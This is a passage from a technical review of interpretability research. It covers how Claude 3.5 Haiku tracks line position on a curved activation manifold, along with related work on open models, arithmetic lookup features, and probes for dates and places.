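This equals 1 when Δ is zero, 0 at 72 degrees, about −0.25 at 108 degrees, 0 again at 144 degrees and 0.2 at 180 degrees. A few slow waves cannot add up to one narrow peak without leaving smaller bumps elsewhere. The bumps correspond to ripples in activation space, where the curve bends back and forth instead of following a plain circle.

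The bending increases the angle between neighbouring vectors, as Olah, one of the study's authors, had suspected. With 150 counts, adjacent vectors are 3.4 degrees apart on this loop, compared with 2.4 degrees on a plain circle.

The researchers also ran a simulation in which 100 points moved on a sphere in six dimensions. Each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the rest, and the points settled into a rippled curve. In three dimensions, the curve looked like the seam of a baseball. The same shape appeared in Haiku's representations of row and column numbers in tables.

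Gurnee and colleagues' claim that rippled curves are optimal holds only for models that assume each count should resemble only its neighbours. Haiku's curve comes close to the wave construction. Waves explained at most 10 percentage points less of its variance than the same number of best-fitting directions, although evenly spaced waves cannot reproduce the widening ranges. From layer 0 to layer 3, the similarity peaks became narrower and the bumps beside them higher, as the explanation predicts.

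### Comparing the count with the width

The activation on each newline token lies on a second curve, which represents the width of the line that just ended. To compute how close the current line is to that width, the model has to compare points on the two curves, which it does with attention.

An attention head multiplies the current token's activation by one learned matrix and an earlier token's activation by another. The dot product of the results determines how strongly the head attends to the earlier token. Before these multiplications, the probe direction for each count is most similar to the one for the equal width, but the cosine is only about 0.25. After the multiplications in what the researchers call a boundary head, each count's direction best matches that of a slightly larger width, with a cosine of about 1. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such structure.

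A single circle shows why this offset is useful. If count i is at the angle ωi and width k at the angle ωk, a head that rotates the counts forward by ωδ gives the score

$$\cos\omega(k-i-\delta)$$

The score is highest when δ characters remain on the line (k − i = δ). This works equally well for lines of 40 and 140 characters, so the head doesn't need a separate rule for each width. When the score is high, the head attends to the newline and adds to the current token a signal that the end of the line is near.

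On a rippled curve, a single step has to rotate each wave by a different amount. In the five-dimensional example, moving 10 degrees along the loop rotates the first cosine and sine by 10 degrees and the second pair by 20, and one matrix can do both. Gurnee and colleagues point out that most curves with strong bends have no linear map that slides them along themselves, so the head depends on how the counts are arranged as well as on how far apart they are. The weekday circle lost such a map when two days traded places, and here too we could not detect the loss from the features' labels.

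### Why one dimension and one head are not enough

Suppose the model stored the count and the width as lengths along single directions. Even if the head could add constant terms, its score would have the form

$$a\,ik+b\,i+c\,k+d$$

For a fixed width k, this is a straight-line function of i, so it can rise or fall steadily as the line fills up but cannot peak when a chosen number of characters remain. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a one-dimensional code would therefore give the head no natural threshold.

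This argument rules out a peak, but not every comparison. With a = 0, b = 1 and c = −1, the score depends only on i − k, and the function that turns scores into attention weights could convert a steady rise in score into a fairly sharp threshold. Their other argument, about resolution, is stronger. Transformer layers rescale an activation before they use it, so its direction matters more than its length. A straight line spans at most 180 degrees as seen from the origin, however long it is, so 150 counts placed along it are at best 1.2 degrees apart on average. A curve has no such limit because it can keep bending.

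One boundary head would still leave the number of remaining characters ambiguous, because a response that rises and then falls takes the same value on both sides of its peak. The first head the researchers describe responds similarly when 5 or 17 characters remain. Its output changes most when 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters remain. A second head in the same layer is most sensitive from 10 to 20, and a third from 5 to 15.

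Each head's output lies almost along a straight line, but the sum of the three outputs traces a curve in two dimensions that spaces all the distances evenly. Those two dimensions hold 92% of the variance in the representation of characters remaining. After finding one boundary head, the researchers predicted there must be others, and found sets of about three at several layers. This successful prediction is good evidence for the geometric account.

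### Choosing between the word and a newline

About a third of the way through the model, features respond to the number of characters remaining, regardless of the next word. Some later features are active only when the likely next word is too long for the line, and raise the probability of a newline, while others are active when the word just fits, and lower that probability. In the attribution graph for the aluminum prompt, the most influential feature was one that detects a word too long for the line. Its two largest inputs were a feature for the coming word "aluminum" and a feature for the approaching end of the line.

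To describe this step geometrically, Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations about 90% of the way through the model, for each number of characters remaining and each length of the next token, from 1 to 15. The two quantities occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces, with only moderate curvature. In a simplified version with no curvature, r characters remaining and a next word of length l give the vector

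$$r\,\mathbf{u}+l\,\mathbf{v}$$

where **u** and **v** are perpendicular and have length one. The dot product with **u** − **v** is r − l, so the plane where this equals zero separates words that fit from words that don't. For "aluminum" the result is 8 − 10 = −2, and for "tin" it is 8 − 5 = 3.

On real text, a separating plane in three dimensions achieved an AUC of 0.91, meaning that a randomly chosen position where a newline belongs scores higher than a randomly chosen position where it doesn't 91% of the time. Some of the error arises because the researchers measured the length of the true next word, while Haiku has to guess that word.

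The plane is a less complete explanation than the rotation. It doesn't cover words made of several tokens, and the researchers acknowledge that the model must have another method for them. Haiku also doesn't seem to transfer the probability of every overlong word to the newline. When the researchers removed the newlines from a prompt, Haiku's predictions were quite different from those it made at the end of a line.

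### How early heads build the curve

Haiku's token embeddings already contain information about token length. The average embeddings for each length form a rough circle, with an oscillation in a third direction. Several attention heads in the model's first two layers turn these lengths into a running total. Attention heads affect the count representation four times as much as MLPs do, so Gurnee and colleagues left the MLPs out of this part of the analysis.

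At the start of a line, each of these heads attends to the previous newline. After a number of tokens that differs between heads, it begins to spread its attention over the most recent tokens instead, so the amount of attention left on the newline roughly indicates how many tokens the line contains. Since an average token has four or five characters, this gives a first estimate of the character count. The head then adjusts the estimate according to whether the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average.

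One head in layer 0, for example, attends to the newline for about the first four tokens. While it does, its output points towards counts of 5 to 20 characters and away from 30 to 80. By the time it no longer attends to the newline, about eight tokens have passed, and its default estimate is 40 characters. Short recent tokens shift that estimate towards 10 to 35, and long ones shift it higher.

No single head could produce the whole curve, because a head's output is a weighted average of linearly transformed inputs and cannot bend much more than those inputs do. In layer 0, each head's output lies almost along a straight ray. The heads change their outputs at different places in the line of text, and the sum of these outputs is curved. Heads in layer 1 can use this curve as input, and their outputs are curved too.

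The five main heads in layer 0 predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. The model seems to measure line widths in a similar way, with a partly different set of heads. Gurnee and colleagues did not establish how the model combines the lengths of earlier lines. It might use the longest length or a weighted average.

### Removing, replacing and disrupting the count

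The researchers tested whether the model uses the curve by removing the count subspace from the activations at one early layer. Compared with removing a random subspace of the same size, this had a large effect on predictions only where the next token was a newline. A subspace can also hold other features, but such a specific effect suggests that this one mainly holds the count.

They also replaced the count in the aluminum prompt. For a token with true count i, they changed the activation **x** to

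$$\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_i+\boldsymbol{\mu}_c$$

where **μ**ᵢ and **μ**_c are the average activations at the true count and at a chosen count c. They did this on the last two tokens at three early layers, keeping the two counts consistent with each other. Changing only the six-dimensional part of the activation was enough to change whether the model broke the line. A similar replacement in the two-dimensional subspace for characters remaining also controlled the newline. These are direct tests of the mechanism, but both replacements used a single prompt.

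Some counting heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in records of code changes. In those records, it makes sense to start counting from the marker. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line length, the heads divided their attention between the newline and the marker, and the model no longer predicted the newline correctly.

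They then tried 180 two-character strings. Most moderately lowered the probability of a newline from 0.79 but left it as the top prediction. A few had a much larger effect, mostly ones related to code or separators, such as ">>", "}}" and "||". The strings that drew more attention away from the newline tended to disrupt the prediction more. Inserting "@@" also misled Haiku when the researchers asked it directly which of two lines was shorter.

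These results support the account of which heads count characters and where they start counting. They are weaker evidence that the model stores its count on a curve, because a model that stored it on a straight line would make the same mistake if it started counting from the wrong place.

### Attempts to reproduce the result in open models

Outside researchers cannot inspect Claude's activations, so Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, looked for the same structure in models with public weights. They took 1,000 web documents, wrapped them at 150 characters and measured how often each model predicted a newline where one belonged.

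Performance depended on more than size. The four GPT-2 models scored between 12% and 20%, while Pythia 410M, which is smaller than the largest GPT-2, scored 64%. Gemma 2 models scored 71% to 78%, Gemma 3 models 64% to 75%, and Qwen3 models with at least 1.7 billion parameters 61% to 68%. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the training data also affect performance, particularly how much wrapped text they contain.

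They fitted a linear probe at each layer to predict the number of characters since the last newline. They then averaged the activations at each position in the best layer and calculated how much of the variance three directions could explain.

| Model | Best layer | Probe R² | Variance in three directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
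| Pythia 160M | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Pythia 410M | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

In the models where probes could read the position well, the positions also lay in order along smooth curves, as in Haiku. But the signal was never strongest in the first two layers, and most of the curves needed three directions, while Haiku's needed six. Probe scores predicted behaviour poorly. Pythia 160M has a slightly higher probe score than Pythia 410M but predicts only 36% of newlines correctly, and Gemma 3 4B has a low probe score although its family does well at the task.

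Using only one width makes these comparisons less certain. In text wrapped at 150 characters, a line with 100 characters so far always has 50 left. Once the model has inferred the width, a probe for the count could be detecting the distance to the end of the line instead, which Haiku represents separately and in fewer dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this problem by using text wrapped at many widths.

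T-Tech's online version of the study by Sinii and Balagansky also measures how the curve turns. In Llama, the angle in the first two directions moves the same way in 99% of steps, and a full turn takes about 155 characters. Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B have almost the same period. In GPT-2, only 58% of steps go in the dominant direction, little better than chance. Because the test lines were 150 characters long, even the clean curves complete only about one turn, which is weak evidence for a repeating helix.

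Public SAEs for Llama and Gemma 2 contain features that respond to particular stretches of the line, as Haiku's crosscoder does. One Llama feature peaks near 62 characters and one Gemma feature near 69. When Sinii and Balagansky projected the average activations onto the space spanned by the selected features, the curves barely changed. This shows that the features point in the right directions, but it is an easier test than the one on Haiku, which rebuilt the curve from the features' actual strengths. The automatic labels often didn't mention position, so someone relying on them could have missed the counting features.

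The division into stretches is sometimes present in the network, rather than added by the dictionary. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined eight transcoder features with clear peaks in layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B. Seven of them each followed the response of a single MLP neuron across the line. At that layer, at least, individual neurons respond to separate ranges of positions, so a description in terms of local features matches parts of the network.

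In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct causal test in an open model, Llama 3.1 8B. They also found the best probe at layer 5, with an R² of 0.86, and three directions that held 96.8% of the variance in the averages. Removing those three directions raised the model's average error in placing newlines at a width of 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters. Removing three random directions had no effect.

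The evidence for an ideal helix is weaker. Todd and colleagues used probes to find a cosine, a sine and a straight count direction, which together define a helix. Removing these three probe directions did little damage at the widths used to fit them, though the error grew for wider lines. The helix accounted for 69% of the variance in the activations up to 150 characters, but only 18% when they extended the range to 300, because the curve did not make a second turn in those three dimensions.

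They then trained a small set of added weights to move Llama's activations towards the ideal helix, without rewarding correct newlines. Across widths up to 300, the average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the task. But copying only the improved helix coordinates into the original model reduced the error only slightly, to 12.9, so most of the improvement must depend on other changes from the training. Training a single straight direction to match the count worked nearly as well as the helix, with an error of 7.9.

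There is good evidence that Llama uses a low-dimensional representation of position, but not that it needs a helix specifically. Neither Sinii and Balagansky nor Todd and colleagues traced the attention heads that would build or rotate the curve, so their results leave open whether these models compare the count with the width the way Haiku does.

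## Whether features and shapes describe the same computation

A defender of sparse dictionaries could argue that the dictionary did not miss the counting curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku, because ten features reconstruct the curve almost exactly and led the researchers to it. On this view, the features and the curve are two correct descriptions of the same activations. Gurnee and colleagues call this feature-manifold duality.

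### Two descriptions of one object

The character count can be read either from the strengths of the ten features or from the nearest point on the curve. Gurnee and colleagues expect most geometric structures in networks to have both a feature description, which approximates the shape with local pieces, and a geometric description, which uses coordinates for the whole shape.

The duality extends to what the network does with the count. A boundary head compares the current count with the line width by multiplying two activations, **x** and **y**, through its learned matrix M. If the dictionary rebuilds both activations, then apart from constants and reconstruction error,

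$$\mathbf{x}^{\top}M\mathbf{y}=\sum_i\sum_j f_i\,g_j\,(\mathbf{d}_i^{\top}M\mathbf{k}_j)$$

Here fᵢ and **d**ᵢ are the strengths and directions of the count features, and gⱼ and **k**ⱼ are those of the line-width features. Each bracket is a fixed number that measures how strongly one pair of features attracts the head's attention. Ten features in each family give 100 such numbers, which produce the same score as rotating one curve to line up with the other.

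In the 2024 update from Anthropic, Olah gives a more general reason to expect this. If a value on a manifold stays fixed and only its intensity changes, the activation moves along a ray. The ray has one meaning, so it behaves like a one-dimensional feature. The manifold is an infinite, continuous collection of such rays. This explains why probes and steering vectors that use a single direction can work on a curved representation. For example, a researcher who cares only about the value "42 characters" needs only the ray for 42.

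Olah thinks it is plausible that any multidimensional feature can be described as a collection of one-dimensional ones. He would still prefer to describe it as a manifold when the points between those features have meaning, which they mostly did not on Llama's weekday circle. He also asks whether some rays are more natural than others. No ray is special on a perfect circle, so a dictionary's choice of rays there reflects the dictionary more than the network. There is more reason to think the counting features are natural, because dictionaries of three sizes divided Haiku's curve in similar places.

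### What the features contributed

The best evidence for the defence is practical. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to do without features, partly to test whether they needed them, and failed. The attribution graph then showed links from features on earlier newlines to features that predict a newline. When the researchers traced the attention behind those links, the leading pair was a feature for "the previous line was 40 to 60 characters long" and a feature for "the current count is 35 to 50". Several counting features were often active together at different strengths, which suggested they were pieces of a continuous shape.

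This was a single attempt by a team that was learning the task as it went, so it is not a controlled comparison. Later researchers found similar curves in open models using probes and averages, but they already knew what to look for from the work on Haiku.

Gurnee and colleagues recommend choosing a description to suit the task. They used features to get oriented, the six-dimensional subspace for interventions, and the curve to understand how attention heads build and rotate the count. They relied on features alone for the steps that involve meaning, such as predicting "aluminum". Fitting a shape takes researchers a lot of time and is straightforward only when they already know which continuous variable to measure.

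### The complexity tax

Gurnee and colleagues also concede that a dictionary can correctly describe a computation and still leave researchers understanding it "in a needlessly complicated way". They call this the complexity tax. In the boundary head, the 100 interaction numbers look unrelated until someone sorts both families of features by position. The largest numbers then appear where the width is slightly greater than the count, a simple pattern that a single rotation accounts for.

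Gurnee and colleagues suggest other ways to reduce the tax besides finding a curve, such as grouping features into hierarchies or looking for large-scale structure in the network's weights. They describe their result as an existence proof rather than a general recipe, since they found the curve by hand.

Whether the longer description is only inconvenient depends on what it leaves out. Addition is a good test because researchers have described it using both features and shapes.

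### Adding 36 and 59 with a lookup table

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder to trace how Haiku completes "36+59=". To find out what each feature responds to, they measured its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

To add 36 and 59, Haiku computes the last digit and the approximate size of the sum in parallel. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a lookup feature for that pair of digits, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. A feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates one for sums near 92. Together, these results give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

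Haiku needs the lookup step, which detects particular pairs of numbers, because a simple detector cannot recognise a sum directly. Such a detector adds a contribution from each number and responds when the total passes a threshold. If it responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because these pairs use the same four contributions as the first two.

When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98, which is the right size but has the wrong last digit. Reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91. The researchers advise against reading much into the exact digits, because Haiku adding 9 to itself would explain the 98, but adding 6 to itself would have given 92, not 91.

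The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active outside arithmetic prompts. In a table of astronomical measurements, it is active where a period starts at minute 6, lasts about 39 minutes and should end at minute 45. It is also active in citations, where Haiku can work out the year of publication from the journal's volume number and founding date. In one citation, the researchers replaced this feature with the lookup feature for 9 and 9, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is strong evidence that the lookup feature is part of the computation and not just a good label for one prompt.

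### Neurons as heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found something similar by studying single neurons rather than dictionary features in Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late layer were enough to recover most of the model's arithmetic performance.

They compared the problems to which each neuron responds most strongly with the problems that fit a simple rule, such as "the first number is even" or "the result is between 150 and 180". If the overlap was large enough, they assigned the neuron to that rule. They matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to rules this way. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", many small rules that each slightly raise the scores of plausible answers.

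To test this, they switched off all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy on the problems to which the heuristic applied fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, and it generally fell less on other problems. Some accuracy remained, as expected, because several heuristics support each answer. Problems the model got wrong had more applicable neurons, on average, than problems it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of heuristics. However, the applicable neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support on the problems it got wrong.

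Kantamneni and Tegmark described GPT-J's neurons with periodic functions instead of rules. They modelled each neuron's input as a sum of linear terms and cosines in a, b and a + b, using the same four periods as their helix and 27 parameters per neuron. They kept the most important 1% of neurons and replaced their inputs with the fitted values, which preserved roughly 75% of the performance those neurons gave with their real inputs.

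The two accounts overlap heavily. "The first number is even" is one of the two positions on the circle with period 2, and "the sum ends in 5" is one of the ten whole-number positions on the circle with period 10. Switching off a neuron that detects even numbers cannot show which account is right, because both accounts include that neuron.

The descriptions in terms of features and shapes do not overlap completely. A circle with period 100 cannot pick out only the results from 150 to 180, because it would also pick out those from 250 to 280. Nikankin and colleagues argue that Fourier features are only part of a more complex mechanism. Haiku's attribution graphs support this, since they include features for numbers that begin with 9 or 95, which do not fit a description in terms of waves.

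### A lookup feature as a patch on two circles

The lookup table for last digits has 100 entries, one for each pair. The angle-sum rule covers all 100 pairs on a circle with period 10, where each step is 36 degrees. For example, it puts the sum of 6 and 9 at 180 degrees, the position of 5.

A single threshold can turn positions on two such circles into a lookup feature. If a and b are the last digits of the two numbers, a detector for 6 and 9 could have the strength

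$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(36^\circ(a-6))+\cos(36^\circ(b-9))-1.9\big)$$

The two cosines add to 2 when the digits are 6 and 9. If either digit is off by one, they add to 1.81, which is below the threshold, so the detector responds to only one entry in the table. With a threshold of 1.7, it would also respond to the four neighbouring entries. Each pair of positions on the two circles corresponds to one point on the surface of a doughnut, and the lookup feature covers a small patch around the point for 6 and 9.

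One hundred of these detectors cover every pair of digits. Suppose the detector for digits p and q adds an arrow at the angle 36°(p + q) to a circle for the answer. For any two whole digits, only one detector is active, and its arrow points where the angle-sum rule would put the answer. A network made of thresholds can therefore use a lookup table to carry out the rotation.

Haiku's own feature responds to 6 and 9 in either order. A detector that treats both numbers alike and only adds their contributions would also respond to 6 + 6 or 9 + 9, so Haiku must need another step. The attribution graph also does not establish that Haiku's digit features lie on circles. The construction shows only that finding lookup features is not evidence against circles.

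A network that learns to add does not necessarily use circular representations. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that the tokenizer determines whether they appear in models trained from scratch on addition. When a number takes several tokens, each output token is a sum modulo 1,000, which pushes the model towards circular representations.

### Choosing a description

The angle-sum rule is much shorter than the table of 100 last digits. A table that size could hold any of 10¹⁰⁰ different operations, nearly all of them nonsense. As with the shuffled weekdays, a random table could have just as many features, just as well labelled, so the list of features doesn't reflect the regularity of addition.

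The rule loses some of this advantage when the network does things the rule does not cover. A full account of Haiku's arithmetic would also need the features for leading digits and a feature that favours "simple" numbers, such as 360, small numbers and multiples of 100. There is still a lot to shorten, since the Anthropic researchers found 2,931 features that are prominent in two-digit addition in a smaller 18-layer model.

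A rule fitted to some numbers makes predictions about the others, but a list of lookup features makes none for a pair it lacks. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix to some numbers and left others out. When they projected the held-out numbers onto the helix, those numbers continued the pattern.

Positions between whole digits could also help distinguish the two descriptions. In the construction above, if a is 6.5 and b is 9, two detectors respond equally and their combined arrow points at 198 degrees, as the rule predicts. If a is 6.5 and b is 9.5, the direction is still right, but the arrow is only about 8% as long as it is for whole digits. A slightly higher threshold would remove it. A smooth rotation would keep the arrow at full length, so a researcher could look for this weakening in a real network. But ordinary sums never produce such positions, so a failure there would not show that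 the rule is wrong for whole numbers.

A description can also work on new data without matching the model's computation. In the discussion of *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, a LessWrong post, one participant suggested that a faithful description is one that still works outside the training data. The person who replied agreed that a faithful copy should pass this test, but noted that two models could multiply any numbers perfectly by different methods.

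The feature and shape descriptions have each predicted the results of some interventions. Swapping lookup features changed the year in a citation as expected. When Feucht and colleagues transferred positions between tasks, months changed into the expected numbers. But a single feature's label is often a poor guide to what happens when someone changes the feature.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same SAE feature in many contexts in Gemma 2 2B and compared the changes in the model's output scores. Few features changed the scores in one consistent direction. Features linked to stored facts, such as the country a city is in, more often had effects confined to a few directions. Features linked to operations, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, mostly had scattered effects, as expected when the output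 depends on which word the model copies.

A feature's label can be correct without telling us what effect the feature will have. When Haiku completes "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 push towards the answer 9, but they also feed the multiplication that leads to 27. Hoang and colleagues did not move activations along curves, so their results do not show that shapes have more consistent effects than features. *Convergent Evolution* reports that models with similar number representations can differ fundamentally in how those representations function, so we can't predict how two models will respond just from finding the same shape in both.

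Features are clearly easier to discover than shapes. The transcoder revealed Haiku's lookup features without anyone specifying last digits in advance, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the periods and the form of the helix themselves. Sparse features also revealed steps in the line-breaking task that nobody had described geometrically. A researcher studying an unfamiliar behaviour would therefore do better to start with features and look for a shape when several of them vary together.

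The defence of sparse dictionaries thus succeeds for discovery and, when the error is low, for reconstruction. It is weakest for the rule that connects the features, which a researcher could recover from the interaction numbers only after choosing the right features and putting them in order. This is fairly easy for addition, because labels such as "ends in 6" show the order. For Haiku's counting features, the researchers had to find the order by measuring responses on text with known line lengths. Labels like those on Goodfire's rhyme shape give a reader almost nothing to sort by.

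## What probes find about time, space and order

Researchers have traced much of the calculation behind addition and line breaking. For most other ordered quantities, such as dates, places and the order of facts in a prompt, the evidence comes from probes and a few interventions. Almost none of these studies trained a sparse dictionary on the same activations, so they can show that activations have a certain shape, but not that a dictionary would miss it.

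### Places and dates on a line

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran tens of thousands of names through Llama 2 models and trained linear probes on the activations at the last token of each name. Some probes predicted latitude and longitude, and others predicted dates, such as the year a song came out or a historical figure died. On held-out names in the 70B model, the probes reached an R² of 0.91 for places around the world, 0.36 for places in New York City and 0.89 for the release dates of songs, films and books. Nonlinear probes did little better, so Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models represent space and time linearly.

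They also raised a good objection to their own maps. Suppose a model has a separate direction for each country but no map. A probe could learn to assign each country's direction that country's latitude and longitude. It would score well by putting every city near the centre of its country, but the geography would be in the probe rather than the model.

To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the probe's training data. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Guessing would score 0.5. In the 70B model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe put the missing countries in roughly the right direction from the others but at the wrong absolute position, which Gurnee and Tegmark considered weak evidence for a real map. The objection is weaker for time,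 since leaving out a whole century of historical figures raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119.

Gurnee and Tegmark fixed the activity of one neuron that tracks release dates in the 7B model, and the predicted decade of a song, a film and a book changed. This shows that the neuron influences predicted dates, but not that the model uses the probe's whole axis. They suggested sparse autoencoders only as future work. They guessed that the model's own coordinates form a mesh of reference points at several scales, which would closely resemble tiling.

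Modell (2026) reused two of the same datasets in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*. An ordinary probe predicts the date itself, whereas Modell's method searches for the functions of the date that a linear probe can predict best. It found several in the middle of Llama 2 7B, and some were easier to predict than the date. After a rotation that favours localised functions, these functions distinguished the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. The dates must therefore lie on a curve, because if they lay on a straight line, a linear probe's output could not be high in the 1970s and low on both sides. The 2023 probes had measured one direction of this curve, as the first probes for character counts did in Haiku.

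Moving activations along the curve changed the years the model gave for songs, films and books, so later layers use at least part of this structure. The result for places is harder to interpret because many of the localised functions picked out single American states, which would also happen in a model with one direction per state and no map. Modell used a supervised probe and no dictionary, so the curve is evidence of geometry but doesn't show that a dictionary fails to capture it.

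### Distance along a concept

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) proposes a theory of what distances on such a curve mean. It treats a concept as a set of values with a distance d between each pair. For two years, d is the number of years between them. For two days of the year, d is the number of days between them, counted the shorter way round the calendar.

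The theory makes two assumptions. First, each value z has its own unit vector φ(z), which changes continuously with z. Second, for nearby values, the cosine similarity of the vectors depends only on the distance between the values, and falls as that distance grows. If the similarity is g(d²), then g(0) = 1 and

$$\lVert\phi(z)-\phi(z')\rVert^2 = 2-2g(d^2)\approx -2g'(0)\,d^2$$

A small step of length d along the concept is therefore a step of length cd in activation space, where c is the square root of −2g′(0). Any path consists of small steps, so its length on the manifold is c times its length in the concept. This holds only for distances measured along the curve, because two points far apart along the curve can be close in a straight line if it bends back on itself.

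The rippled loop of character counts gives a quick check. The similarity of two counts at a small angle Δ is about 1 − Δ² on the five-dimensional loop, so c is √2, and about 1 − Δ²/2 on a plain circle, so c is 1. The ratio explains why neighbouring counts were 3.4 degrees apart on the loop and 2.4 degrees apart on the circle.

Modell and colleagues tested the theory on three concepts by measuring distances along each curve from point to neighbouring point. In a text-embedding model from OpenAI, the days of the year form a loop, and distances along it correlate at 0.97 with distances around the calendar. Colour names form a loop in order of hue, though their distances fit less well. For both, the researchers first reduced the embeddings to a few dimensions, and the dimensions they dropped often also had structure.

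GPT-2 represents the years of the twentieth century along a curve, in almost perfect order, with recent years further apart than early ones. When the researchers replaced each year with the logarithm of its distance from 2019, the year GPT-2 was released, the correlation rose to 0.99. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. They chose the scale after the plain one had failed, so the 0.99 describes the curve but doesn't confirm a prediction.

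The GPT-2 result is also the only clear case here that involves a dictionary, and the dictionary helped. Modell and colleagues used the SAE features that Engels and colleagues had grouped together to separate the years from everything else in the activation. The reconstruction from these features was accurate enough to show both the order of the years and their uneven spacing. Modell and colleagues did not try a dictionary on the colours or the days of the year, so their results don't show how well one would capture those curves.

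### Comparing candidate shapes

Modell and colleagues had to propose a distance for each concept by hand. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, turned this into a systematic comparison. Ordinary multidimensional scaling draws a map from a table of distances, such as the driving distances between cities. In the supervised version, the table comes from a hypothesis about the shape. If activation **x**ᵢ has the label yᵢ, the method looks for a linear projection W into three dimensions that minimises

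$$\sum_{i<j}\Big(\lVert W(\mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{x}_j)\rVert^2-d(y_i,y_j)^2\Big)^2$$

Each candidate shape has its own formula for d. With dates scaled so that the year runs from 0 to 1, four of the candidates give these distances:

| Candidate | Formula for d | Start to middle of year | Start to end of year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | $\lvert y-y'\rvert$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Semicircle | $2\sin(\tfrac{\pi}{2}\lvert y-y'\rvert)$ | 1.41 | 2 |
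| Circle | $2\sin(\pi\min(\lvert y-y'\rvert,\,1-\lvert y-y'\rvert))$ | 2 | 0 |
| Clusters | 0 if the labels match, otherwise 1 | 1 | 1 |

If a model puts December next to January, no linear projection will place them at opposite ends of a line, so a line will fit the months badly. The researchers measure the fit on held-out examples by stress, the sum of squared errors in the distances divided by the sum of squared target distances. They report its negative logarithm, so higher scores are better.

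The researchers' prompts describe three people doing something at different times and then ask about one of them. In models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, a circle generally fitted calendar dates best, and a logarithmic line fitted durations. The researchers warn that their duration labels were spaced logarithmically, which could have produced the logarithmic fit.

The best-fitting shape also depended on the question. After the same list of birthdays, the activation at the end of the prompt fitted a circle when the question was who was oldest, and separate clusters when it was who was born in spring. *Context Is King* (2026) reports similarly that the prompt determines how Gemma and Qwen models arrange a set of concepts such as days. That study examined at most twelve average activations in one late layer, and its interventions showed where the operation happens but did not test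 the shape. If both results hold more widely, a shape that researchers find with one kind of prompt may be absent with another.

Tiblias and colleagues added random noise to the subspace they had found at the date token in Llama 3.2 3B. Noise in as few as two dimensions lowered accuracy, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. The model's accuracy therefore depends on the subspace, but the test doesn't show whether it depends on the shape the points form there, because noise would lower accuracy whatever the shape.

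The method can only rank shapes that someone has proposed, and the scores are often close. For the locations of cities in Llama 3.2 3B, a sphere scored highest at 2.29, and the next best candidate scored 2.12. But the fits don't come only from searching thousands of dimensions, since real labels for durations in the same model scored 2.17 and shuffled labels scored 0.47.

Neither study compared the shapes it found with a dictionary's. The method of Tiblias and colleagues could easily be used for this, by scoring the same candidate shapes on a dictionary's reconstructions. If the circle fitted the original activations much better than the reconstructions, the dictionary would have lost some of the circular structure.

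### Does an ordered time axis go with correct answers?

In *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) asked whether models with a more orderly representation of time also reason better about it. Their benchmark has 15,000 questions in English, German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa. It covers date arithmetic, time zone conversion, and which of two events came first. They used the R² of probes for the day, month and year to measure how linear a model's time axis is.

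Across models, linearity correlated with average accuracy at 0.77 in English, 0.75 in Chinese, 0.44 in German, 0.34 in Arabic and only 0.10 in Hausa. The year was usually the most informative part of the date. In Hausa and Arabic, accuracy on date arithmetic depended more on how badly the tokenizer broke up the date. Fragmentation correlated with accuracy at −0.97 in Hausa and −0.89 in Arabic. For example, Gemma 3's tokenizer splits "Oktoba", the Hausa word for October, into three pieces.

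A regression on 285,000 answers from 19 models showed the same pattern. In English, German and Chinese, the standardised coefficient was 0.087 for linearity and 0.009 for fragmentation. In Arabic and Hausa, fragmentation was the stronger predictor, with a coefficient of −0.126.

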